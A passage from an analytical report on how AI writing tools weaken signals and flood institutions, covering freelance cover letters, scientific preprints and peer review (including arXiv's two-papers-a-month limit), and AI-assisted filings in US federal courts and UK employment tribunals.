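The evidence that letters lost their value is stronger. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the tool may not have caused all of the decline. But both made letters easy to tailor, so the result still supports the signalling explanation.

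Letters written without the tool also lost value. Their link with callbacks weakened by 36 percent, compared with 70 percent for letters written with it. Workers may have used ChatGPT for some of the letters written without the tool. But employers could not reliably tell which letters had taken effort, so people who still wrote their own probably got less in return. Other applicants' use of AI reduced the value of these people's work, which is an externality.

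Employers who had hired on the site before adjusted more than newcomers. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half among experienced employers and by 28 percent among newcomers. Employers also relied more on the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews. Its link with callbacks grew 22 percent stronger.

Across the market as a whole, Cui and colleagues found no difference in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, or in the prices workers asked for or received. If the tool did bring its users more callbacks while total interviews stayed the same, other applicants got fewer.

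The number of applications didn't rise much either, possibly because the site capped them at 6 a month for free members and 100 for members paying $8.95. Such limits are often weaker elsewhere. Cui and colleagues cite a 45 percent rise in job applications on LinkedIn in a year, and many observers attribute much of it to AI. Employers there may be reading more letters while learning less from each.

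### Wasted attention and wrong choices

Spam wastes the recipient's attention. Losing a signal leads the recipient to make worse choices, and this can happen even if every letter is truthful, well written and relevant.

Suppose 50 people apply for a job, 10 of them are very able, and the employer has time to interview five. Before AI, 10 applicants sent tailored letters, and 6 of those came from very able people. The employer picked five of those 10 at random and met three very able applicants on average. With AI, all 50 send tailored letters, so a random five include an average of one very able applicant.

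In the example, the employer receives the same number of letters and spends the same time on them. A spam filter would not help, because there are no bad letters to remove. Better AI would not help either, and could make things worse by making the letters more similar. This kind of volume harm depends on how many applicants use AI, so it can grow even if the number of letters doesn't.

Galdin and Silbert estimated who would win and lose if letters conveyed no information. They built a model in which workers choose a price and how much effort to put into a letter, and employers infer ability from what they see. They fitted it to data from before AI writing tools spread, then simulated the same market without letters.

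| Outcome | Change when letters convey nothing |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | 19 percent less often |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | 14 percent more often |
| Average wages | 5 percent lower |
| Jobs that lead to a hire | 1.5 percent fewer |
| Workers' total gain from the market | 4 percent lower |
| Employers' total gain | Less than 1 percent higher |
| Combined gain of both | 1 percent lower |

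Able workers lose jobs partly because employers can no longer recognise them. They also tend to charge more, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so they do badly once employers distinguish applicants mainly by price. Employers hire less able workers but pay lower wages, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Workers save time on writing applications, but not enough to make up for lower wages and fewer jobs.

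The overall loss is 1 percent, which is small compared with the change in who gets hired. The most able workers lost almost a fifth of their jobs, and a policymaker who looked only at the total might miss this.

The simulation deliberately leaves out everything else that AI changes. For example, AI can help a weak programmer do better work, so an employer who chose the wrong person would lose less. Galdin and Silbert also infer ability from how workers set prices and how much effort they put into letters, so the accuracy of their estimates depends on how well the model describes that behaviour.

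The model predicts a fall in wages that Cui and colleagues did not find. One reason may be that the simulation removes letters as a signal completely, whereas workers used the site's tool for only 17 percent of applications in the period that Cui and colleagues studied. Another may be that employers could turn to reputation scores. Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that these scores are a poor substitute, because reputation and workers' other visible characteristics explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. If so, employers may be hiring less able workers without knowing it, since a website built by a weaker programmer can still count as a completed job.

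### Whether cover letters were worth keeping

Some of what letters measured had little to do with the job. A programmer who writes excellent code may write awkward English, and employers on a site with users in almost every country may have passed over many such people. Letters also favoured applicants who could afford the hired help that Schneier and Sanders mention. From this point of view, AI removes an unfair obstacle for applicants and a test that employers should not have relied on.

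The data give some support to the claim that letters were a poor test. Even before the AI tool, tailoring accounted for less than 0.03 percent of the variation in callbacks, after allowing for price, reputation and other factors. That figure is low partly because callbacks are rare and unpredictable, and counting shared words is a crude measure of tailoring. Galdin and Silbert's scores, which come closer to a human reader's judgement, have an estimated correlation of 0.55 with ability, which is far from perfect but much better than no test.

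Help with writing can also reveal ability that poor writing hides. Cui and colleagues cite work by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) on older writing software that mainly corrects spelling and grammar. Jobseekers who had this help were hired more often, and their employers were no less satisfied. If spelling were a good guide to ability, those employers should have been less satisfied.

A worker who uses software only to correct spelling and grammar still has to read the job description and explain how to do the work. The corrections remove a misleading difference between applicants but keep an informative one, whereas software that writes the whole letter removes both.

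Some applicants still put effort into their letters after AI drafts them. Cui and colleagues found that workers whose letters were more tailored before AI spent longer editing the AI's drafts. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is large relative to the average chance of 0.44 percent. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not have caused the offers. Either way, employers seem to have noticed something about these applications that the measure of shared words doesn't capture.

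Job advertisements can become less informative in the same way. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles and Horton (2025) in which AI help with writing job advertisements led employers to post more of them but not to make more hires. This may be because the effort of writing an advertisement used to discourage employers who weren't serious about hiring. If so, applicants would waste time on jobs that nobody intends to fill.

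Whether hiring becomes fairer depends on what employers use in place of letters. Reputation scores are harder to fake, but they favour people who already have work. A newcomer to Freelancer.com has no reviews, and a well-tailored letter used to be one of the few ways to make up for that. Cui and colleagues expect the loss to be more serious for first-time jobseekers and university applicants, who often have no record of past work to show instead.

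## Scientific papers and the limited supply of reviewers

A researcher who submits a paper asks other researchers to spend hours checking it, usually for no pay. AI has made papers much quicker to produce, but the number of people qualified to check them grows slowly.

### From draft to publication

In many fields, researchers post their drafts as preprints, which anyone can read before other experts have reviewed them. The largest preprint server, arXiv, covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. Its hundreds of volunteer moderators check that submissions are on topic and look like research. According to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator who finds a paper acceptable does nothing, and the server posts it.

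Peer review takes much longer. The author submits the paper to a journal or conference, where an editor can turn it down at once (a desk rejection) or send it to several researchers in the same field. These reviewers look for mistakes and judge whether the paper adds anything new. If they reject it, the author often tries another journal, where new reviewers start from the beginning.

AI has reduced the work needed for most steps before submission, including searching the literature, writing code, analysing data and above all writing the text. Some reviewers use it too. *More Versus Better, Part III*, from the management journal Organization Science, reports signs of AI in more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews.

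### How much output has risen

Submissions to the main machine-learning conferences have risen sharply. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR received 7,243 for its 2024 meeting and 19,525 for its 2026 meeting (the later figure is from ICLR, 2026). Much of this growth would have happened without AI tools, because AI research itself has boomed. But submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, whose field has had no such boom, have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT appeared. The journal attributes most of that increase to AI-generated text.

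Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to estimate how using AI affects individual researchers' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law), leaving out papers on core AI topics. To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its wording with that of the originals. They assumed that researchers started using AI in the month of their first flagged abstract, then compared these researchers' output with that of similar researchers who had not started.

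Output appeared to rise by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 percent, compared with 24 to 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This difference is consistent with AI helping most where writing in English is hardest.

But Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method finds an increase even when AI has no effect. For example, an author might submit two papers in half of all months and none in the rest, for an average of one a month, while a faulty detector flags 30 percent of papers at random. A two-paper month has only a 49 percent chance of having no paper flagged, so the months before the first flag include fewer two-paper months and average 0.66 papers.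 The months after it average 1, so the author appears to have become 52 percent more productive even though their submission rate hasn't changed.

Renault and colleagues confirmed this with real arXiv data. They found similar increases between 2020 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed, and when they flagged papers for containing ordinary words such as "theory" or "from". The differences between groups of authors are also doubtful, because the false increase grows with the share of papers that the detector flags, and that share is probably higher among people who need help with English. AI may still affect output, but the best evidence so far is the growth in total submissions, which can't separate AI from other causes.

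### Polished writing as a guide to quality

The 2025 study's other main finding, which Renault and colleagues did not examine, is about writing style. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, whereas among papers with signs of AI, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 showed the same reversal.

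The formula measures how elaborate the writing is, not how good it is. The result also doesn't show that AI made any paper worse, since authors with weak findings may rely on it more. But it suggests that editors have lost a quick, imperfect guide to quality, much as employers did with cover letters. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*, 2026) that AI makes articles sound better while "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

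Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's reputation and institution. That would hurt little-known researchers abroad, who are among those with the most to gain from help with English.

### Why reviewers are scarce

ICLR's 2026 meeting needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or about four each. Conferences can ask authors to review, so the pool of reviewers grows when more people write papers, but not when the same people write more papers each. If every paper has three authors and needs three reviews, each author owes one review for each paper they co-write. Someone who goes from two papers a year to six then owes six reviews instead of two.

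New authors are not yet experienced reviewers. Su and Su, who oversee research integrity at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

A business that is short of workers can raise wages, but journals traditionally pay reviewers nothing. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, argue that a shortage of reviewers can start a feedback loop. Overworked reviewers make more mistakes, which improves weak papers' chances and encourages more people to submit them. For example, if submitting a paper takes 5 hours and acceptance is worth 100 hours to its author, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 5 percent. If a weak paper has a 2 percent chance under careful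 review, its author won't submit it. If hurried reviewing raises that chance to 8 percent, the author will submit it, leaving reviewers even less time for other papers.

### Two papers a month

In September 2016, arXiv received 9,869 submissions. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

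The server had already tried narrower rules. Gault (2026) reports that in 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and that in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to be endorsed by an established one. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI slop. According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires unmistakable evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist. Bans also take staff time. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* pointed out that someone has to judge each case and answer appeals, and that thousands of preprints a year may contain invented references.

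On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter, in all fields, to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators have spent time on them. Papers that authors withdraw before they are public don't count. The limit applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. The new rule is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault quotes, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate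 amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the limit, arguing that if a small group causes the problem, the rule should target that group. Instead, it affects a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. A paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale, can get around it by rotating submitters. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Avasthi also objects to tying the pace of science to the hours volunteers can spare, and would rather have AI do more of the moderating. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there are good explanations for their output (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

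Avasthi is right that a rule aimed at the worst offenders would be fairer. But arXiv's moderators are short of time, and identifying those offenders would take them longer than applying a simple count, which takes almost no time.

In October, the first month under the limit, submissions rose 4 percent from September to a record 42,152. Data & Society puts submissions in September 2025 at about 26,000, so they grew by an average of nearly 4 percent a month over the following year. October's total is therefore about what the trend would have produced without the limit.

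This makes a large immediate effect on the total unlikely, but one month of data can't rule out a moderate one. The rule prevented almost 3,000 papers if October would have brought 45,000 without the limit, but none if it would have brought 42,000. Submissions vary from month to month with conference deadlines and the academic calendar, and authors may have needed time to adjust.

The limit might barely affect total submissions even if it works as intended. Data & Society reports that the surge comes mainly from new submitters, and someone posting a first paper never reaches the limit. Waiting times and support tickets would be better measures of success than the total, which isn't what arXiv most needs to reduce. If the limit stopped a few hundred people from each sending ten bad papers, moderators could save a lot of time even while submissions kept rising.

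### When it pays to polish less

Careful, honest researchers may also submit more papers and finish each one less thoroughly. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) models how a researcher would respond to an ideal AI system, one that saves time, costs almost nothing and adds no errors.

Each project in the model begins with a discovery phase, in which the researcher forms hypotheses, runs experiments and learns how valuable the project is. The researcher then either abandons the project or develops it into a paper. Developing it involves required work, such as making figures and formatting references, and optional work, such as follow-up experiments. The researcher chooses how much optional work to do, and each week of it adds value, but less than the week before.

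The researcher wants the highest possible value per week over many projects:

value per week = average value gained per project / average time spent per project

This average is also the opportunity cost of a week, meaning what the researcher gives up by not spending it on other projects. The researcher does best to keep improving a paper until another week would add less than the average, and then move on. The researcher should abandon any project that would earn less than the average per week of development.

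When discovery and required work take less time, the average value a researcher produces per week rises, so the researcher stops polishing each paper sooner. In an invented example, discovery and required work take 16 weeks. Four weeks of polishing achieve half of a project's full value, eight weeks two thirds, and twelve weeks three quarters. Eight weeks yields the most value per week. Each paper then takes 24 weeks, so the researcher finishes two in a 48-week year, together worth 1.33 fully developed projects.

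AI now cuts the 16 weeks of required work to 4. A researcher who still spent eight weeks per paper on optional work would finish four papers a year, together worth 2.67 projects. With only four weeks of optional work per paper, the researcher finishes six papers, together worth 3 projects, so polishing less is now the better choice. The researcher achieves more than twice as much as before AI, but reviewers receive three times as many papers, each worth a quarter less.

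Whether researchers also become more selective depends on which step AI speeds up. Suppose a researcher's projects are equally likely to be strong (worth 16), middling (worth 5) or weak (worth 3), and involve no optional work. Before AI, discovery and required work take four weeks each.

| | Projects worth publishing | Papers per year | Average value per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Strong and middling | 4.8 | 10.5 |
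| Discovery takes 1 week | Strong only | 6.9 | 16 |
| Required work takes 1 week | All | 9.6 | 8 |

A middling result no longer justifies four weeks of work when a researcher can quickly discover something better, but even a weak result is worth pursuing when the required work takes only a week. Duede and colleagues expect researchers to become more selective in some technical fields, where AI helps to find promising projects, and less selective in disciplines based on fieldwork, where it mainly speeds up analysis and writing. In this example, reviewers get more papers whether AI speeds up discovery or the required work.

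The model also has a more hopeful case, in which AI speeds up the optional work, such as running extra checks. Researchers then develop each paper more thoroughly, because a week of improvement achieves more. Duede and colleagues' conclusion that AI pushes researchers to do "more, less well" follows only if AI mainly speeds up the other steps. AI systems that can run follow-up analyses overnight make the hopeful case more likely than it was when AI mostly helped with writing.

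If AI made every step four times faster, the researcher in the model would choose the same projects and develop them just as thoroughly. The quality of each paper would stay the same, but reviewers would receive four times as many papers.

The model is theoretical and has not been fitted to data. It also assumes that researchers gain in proportion to the value of their papers. A university that counts publications when deciding promotions gives researchers a stronger reason to polish each paper less.

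### Bad papers or too many papers

The extra papers bring benefits. In the model, a researcher's total output becomes more valuable whichever step AI speeds up. A biologist who used to spend weeks on English prose can now spend that time in the laboratory. Kusumegi and colleagues also mention advances in predicting protein structures and finding new materials, and AI systems now make discoveries in mathematics. Some of these results are easy to check. For example, a computer can confirm a proof written in a suitable formal language, though someone still has to judge whether the theorem matters.

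AI search may broaden what researchers read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened books 26 percent more often, compared with people who came from Google. But the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study in Nature that found scientific attention had narrowed overall. Both findings can be true, because researchers could each read more widely and still crowd into the few topics with the most data for AI to analyse.

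At arXiv, the extra load probably comes mostly from bad papers, because good ones take moderators so little time. Suppose an acceptable paper takes one minute and a doubtful one takes ten. With 20,000 submissions, of which 5 percent are doubtful, moderators need about 480 hours. If submissions double and the doubtful share rises to 15 percent, they need about 1,570 hours, of which the acceptable papers take only about 570. The shares are invented, but Data & Society reports that rejection rates have risen sharply since 2023.

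In peer review, good papers take the most time. An editor can reject a bad one in minutes, whereas a promising one might need three reviewers for five hours each. Organization Science desk-rejects the great majority of the AI-written papers it receives. If a journal gets 420 such papers and spends 20 minutes rejecting each, the rejections take 140 hours. If AI improves until half of them deserve a full review, reviewing those 210 papers alone takes 3,150 hours.

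Authors can also create more work for reviewers by splitting sound research into smaller pieces. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on the same theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse. With three reviewers per paper, splitting one paper's results into five papers raises the number of reviews from three to 15. A reviewer who sees only one of the five may find nothing wrong with it.

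## Courts and public services when filing becomes easy

A court or benefits office usually has to process every claim it receives, whereas a journal editor can reject a weak paper in minutes. Many of these institutions have relied on difficult paperwork to keep the number of claims manageable, and AI now does much of that paperwork. About 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini concern dealings with government, and *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) estimates that this amounts to around 2 billion requests a year.

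### Why people don't claim what they are owed

People who could claim a benefit or sue an employer often don't. They may not know that they qualify (a learning cost), may not manage the forms, documents and deadlines (a compliance cost), or may find it too stressful to explain their problems to one official after another (a psychological cost). *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes how AI can lower all three. A chatbot can compare someone's circumstances with the rules and suggest what they might be entitled to. It can also write the legal text, and more capable agents can fill in forms, collect documents and track deadlines. An agent can chase a late decision or respond to a refusal, which spares the claimant some of the stressful contact with officials.

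Making public services easier to request increased their use before AI too. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where an app for requesting city services led to 33 percent more reports.

A wider road mostly attracts the trips that drivers valued least, but easier paperwork can attract more valuable claims because paperwork is far harder for some people than for others. Suppose a disability benefit is worth £2,000 a year. Someone with a bad back and a good education might fill in the form in an afternoon, while someone with severe depression might struggle for weeks and give up, despite needing the money more. If AI helps the second person apply, the induced claim may do more good than many the office already received.

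Governments often budget on the assumption that some people will give up on claiming benefits. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, the share of eligible people who claim. If 100,000 people qualify for a £1,000 benefit and 60 percent usually claim it, the department needs £60 million. If AI raises take-up to 75 percent, the cost rises to £75 million and the department needs about a quarter more staff time, even though the new claimants were already entitled to the money.

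Budgeting for full take-up would leave money unspent and staff idle in a normal year, and some agencies have a legal duty to keep their overheads low. Schmitz and colleagues add that some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain difficult procedures because the difficulty holds down demand. Freedman makes the same point about regulators and tribunals, which governments designed assuming that few of the people who could use them would.

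### Surges in 11 jurisdictions

Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in the number or complexity of requests that AI causes and that strains a public service. To find possible examples, they used AI models with web search to look through 13 areas of government in 12 countries. The models proposed 2,288 services, and a human reviewer checked the results. A service entered the dataset only if it met three requirements:

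- AI could plausibly make it easier to use.
- There was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- A government official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

The last requirement excluded the most candidates. The final dataset has 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions, and government officials themselves cited AI in 58 of those cases.

Requests became more numerous in 60 percent of the 84 cases and longer or more complex in 90 percent. Both changes occurred in half of the cases. In 34 cases, requests became longer or more complex without a recorded rise in number, so capping the number of requests would do little to help those services.

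Long requests may seem common partly because officials notice them more easily. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A short online form filled in by an AI system looks like any other, so officials may have seen more forms arrive without suspecting that AI was involved.

In most of the cases, ordinary people acting in good faith had a chatbot write the text and did everything else themselves. Exceptions include fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims and mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own.

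The study can't show that AI caused any of these surges, or how large its effect was, and Schmitz and colleagues make no such claim. Only 25 of the cases have figures for several years. Volumes at some of the 12 services they chart began to grow before ChatGPT appeared. They also collected only positive cases, so 84 out of 2,288 doesn't estimate the share of services affected.

They argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is a fair reason to think AI plays some part, but the mistakes needn't be independent. Officials read the same news, and an overstretched agency may find it easier to blame chatbots than to explain its own delays.

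The dataset is more useful for seeing which services are exposed. The most serious cases include court claims and objections to property tax valuations. In these cases, a successful claim is worth a lot of money or obliges officials to do a lot of work, and the difficulty of applying used to be almost the only limit on demand. Services are also more exposed if they accept text of any length online, must by law respond to every request, or have little spare money and staff. Requiring people to appear in person or limiting how often they can apply reduces exposure.

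With tax returns, some of these factors could increase demand while others limit it. In countries where some people can choose whether to file, a person who expects a $60 refund won't spend five hours on the form but might spend ten minutes. AI could therefore bring in many small claims, though no more than one per person per year. Schmitz and colleagues drew their list of factors mainly from theory and earlier surges, and have not tested whether it predicts which services AI will affect. They describe the effects so far as moderate and consider a collapse of services unlikely, partly because governments can restrict access quickly.

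### Americans who sue without a lawyer

Court records provide better evidence because they cover every case, including those that nobody blamed on AI. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines about 2.8 million civil cases filed in American federal courts between fiscal years 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3 percent of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards. In the last quarter of the data, they filed 22.3 percent.

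| Average filings per quarter | Before ChatGPT | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff without a lawyer | 4,152 | 6,423 | +2,271 |
| Plaintiff with a lawyer | 31,654 | 30,637 | −1,017 |
| All filings, including a few in neither group | 36,697 | 37,765 | +1,068 |

Filings without a lawyer rose by 55 percent, but total filings rose by only 2.9 percent, because self-represented plaintiffs had previously filed only about a ninth of cases and lawyers' filings fell.

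The fall in filings with lawyers doesn't necessarily mean that AI replaced lawyers. In civil rights cases, filings with and without lawyers both rose. In a large group of cases under other federal laws, filings with lawyers had been falling since before ChatGPT. Even if AI had led all 1,017 missing plaintiffs to drop their lawyers, they would account for less than half of the additional self-represented filings.

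Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, offer a model that helps to explain where the other plaintiffs came from. A person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. Filing alone is the best choice for claims within this range:

lowest value = cost of drafting / chance of winning alone

highest value = (lawyer's fee − cost of drafting) / (chance of winning with a lawyer − chance of winning alone)

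Suppose a lawyer charges $10,000 and wins 60 percent of cases, while people who file alone win 20 percent and put in drafting effort worth $2,000. Filing alone then makes sense for claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000. If AI cuts the cost of drafting to $500, it makes sense for claims worth between $2,500 and $23,750. People with claims worth $20,000 to $23,750 stop using a lawyer, which doesn't change the number of cases. People with claims worth $2,500 to $10,000, who used to give up, add new cases by filing.

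The timing of the rise fits the gradual spread of AI. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards. The types of case are also consistent with AI use. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the increase occurred in cases that rely on formulaic documents but not in more complex ones. In Cohen-Sasson's data, intellectual property cases, which require specialised knowledge, hardly changed.

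Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, compared prisoners' petitions with other civil cases in 89 federal districts. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier upward trend. Prisoners have much less access to chatbots, so the difference is consistent with an effect of AI. But most prisoners already filed without a lawyer, so their rate of self-representation had little room to rise, which weakens the comparison.

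AI probably caused a good part of the surge, since no other single explanation fits both the timing and the types of case as well. But the three studies use largely the same court records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used separate data.

### What happened to the complaints

Cohen-Sasson inferred whether self-represented plaintiffs had used AI from the text of their complaints, without asking them. The study scored 12,842 complaints on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, a varied vocabulary, and frequent use of words typical of chatbots. It flagged a complaint as AI-written if the combined score exceeded a threshold based on complaints from before ChatGPT.

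Some of those earlier complaints exceed the threshold too, so Cohen-Sasson subtracts their share from the later figure. This leaves 13.9 percent of the later complaints that people wrote without a court's standard form. The share of complaints with strong signs of all three features also rose, from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, which would be unlikely if writing styles had merely drifted. The true share of plaintiffs who used AI is probably higher than 13.9 percent, because the method misses people who used it only for research or light editing.

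Complaints flagged as AI-written had about 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the rest. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints also won no more often than other plaintiffs. The win percentages imply 3 wins in 47 judgments for flagged complaints and 28 in 333 for the others, far too few to tell whether AI made winning more or less likely.

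Part of the gap in dismissals could come from timing. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are dismissed after six months and the other 40 end in some other way after two years. One year after filing, every case that has ended was dismissed, but after two years the dismissal rate is 60 percent. AI use grew over the period, so the flagged complaints are probably newer on average. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending and that the gap may change as they end.

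If the gap is real, one likely reason is that easier drafting makes weaker claims worth filing, just as easier emailing makes less likely buyers worth contacting. Courts would then dismiss a larger share of complaints even if AI drafted every one perfectly.

Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI produces fluent legal prose more reliably than the specific facts a judge needs, and that chatbots may tell users that a weak case is strong. Both harms arise from individual uses of AI, so better AI should reduce them. A chatbot that told users when their case was hopeless might even prevent some of these cases, as a good lawyer does by turning a client away.

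About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the other complaints, so frequent litigants are not the main source. After ChatGPT appeared, the number of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, rose about 31 percent, while the number without one rose about 72 percent. The share with a waiver therefore fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, which suggests that the very poor are not the main source either.

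### The backlog in British employment tribunals

In Britain, workers can take an employer to an employment tribunal without paying a fee, and tribunals rarely order the loser to pay the other side's costs. In the year to March 2026, individual claims rose by 39 percent to 50,000, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), an official series. The tribunals closed only 26,000 cases, 12 percent fewer than the year before, and open cases rose by 55 percent to 64,000. Claims by groups of workers against the same employer fell by 40 percent, but the number of these claims always fluctuates a lot.

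Claims exceeded closed cases by about 24,000 that year. The rise in claims accounted for roughly 14,000 of that growth in the backlog, or more than half, and the fall in closed cases for 3,500. The tribunals were already falling behind, so the remaining 6,500 would have joined the backlog even if neither number had changed from the year before.

The backlog has kept growing, reaching a record 70,000 open individual cases by the end of June, according to the September edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The tribunals closed 6,100 cases that quarter. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly three years even if no new claims arrived. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* reports that cases closed in April had taken an average of 59.6 weeks, almost three months longer than a year earlier. Even someone with a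 strong, concise claim waits longer because of other people's claims, including equally strong ones.

The tribunals' two presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, consider AI "likely behind" an increase in the complexity of claims. In minutes quoted in Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, they also point to interim relief, an order that can make an employer keep paying a dismissed worker until the case ends. The tribunals used to receive about 20 applications for it a year, and most of their offices now receive about that many each month. New guidance has since stressed that applicants must meet a high standard (Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). Few workers would have heard of this specialised remedy without professional advice, so the increase is a plausible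 sign that AI is making it easier for people to learn about their legal options.

The evidence that AI caused the rise in total claims is weaker. The judges call their evidence about complexity anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). An earlier edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* shows that individual claims were last this high in 2012/13, a decade before chatbots. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Workers' rights overhaul pushes Employment Tribunal to breaking point*, links the record backlog to new employment laws. But a lawyer quoted in Scottish Legal News in August still described reforms as upcoming, so these laws probably explain little of the rise in the year to March.

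Changes in government policy can produce surges this large. Immigration appeals in the UK began to rise steeply in 2023 because the Home Office was working through a backlog of old asylum claims. To isolate the effect of AI on employment claims, researchers would need a comparison like the one between American prisoners and other plaintiffs, and nobody has published one.

### Unmet need or shifted effort

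The surges in filings may show how many people used to go without help. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* similarly takes Shah and Levy's findings as a hint that AI may be helping people get to court without a lawyer. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve someone without a lawyer. In 2013, 98 percent of tenants facing eviction in New York had no lawyer. The federal cases that Cohen-Sasson studied number only about 150,000 a year, so the people AI could help there are a small fraction of those who need help.

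Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting, the ability to produce a document that a court will accept, from access to a remedy. The data show more access to drafting but no clear improvement in access to remedies. Access to drafting still has some value by itself, because people often want a judge to hear them even if they lose. If the number of cases rises by half, the number of winners also rises unless the win rate falls by a third or more.

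Alternatively, AI may move effort from the claimant to the public body. An American litigant whose first case had failed used ChatGPT and Claude to prepare a new complaint with 50 additional filings (The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*). Court staff had to read and catalogue all of them before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz calls the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". In the UK, councils and other public bodies also report longer and more frequent complaints, with no additional money to handle them (TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*).

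AI can reduce the total effort a case takes while shifting more of it onto officials. Suppose a claimant used to spend ten hours turning a grievance into five clear pages, which an official read in half an hour. With AI, the claimant spends half an hour and sends 60 pages, which take the official four hours. The total effort has fallen from 10.5 hours to 4.5, but the official now does eight times as much work. The claimant's saved time doesn't give the office more officials, so everyone behind that case waits longer.

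Data on outcomes could help separate these explanations. Suppose an office used to receive 1,000 appeals a year, spend two hours on each, and grant 600. It now receives 1,500 a year.

| | Successful appeals | Success rate of the additional 500 | Staff hours | Hours per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 600 | – | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Unmet need | 900 | 60 percent | 3,000 | 3.3 |
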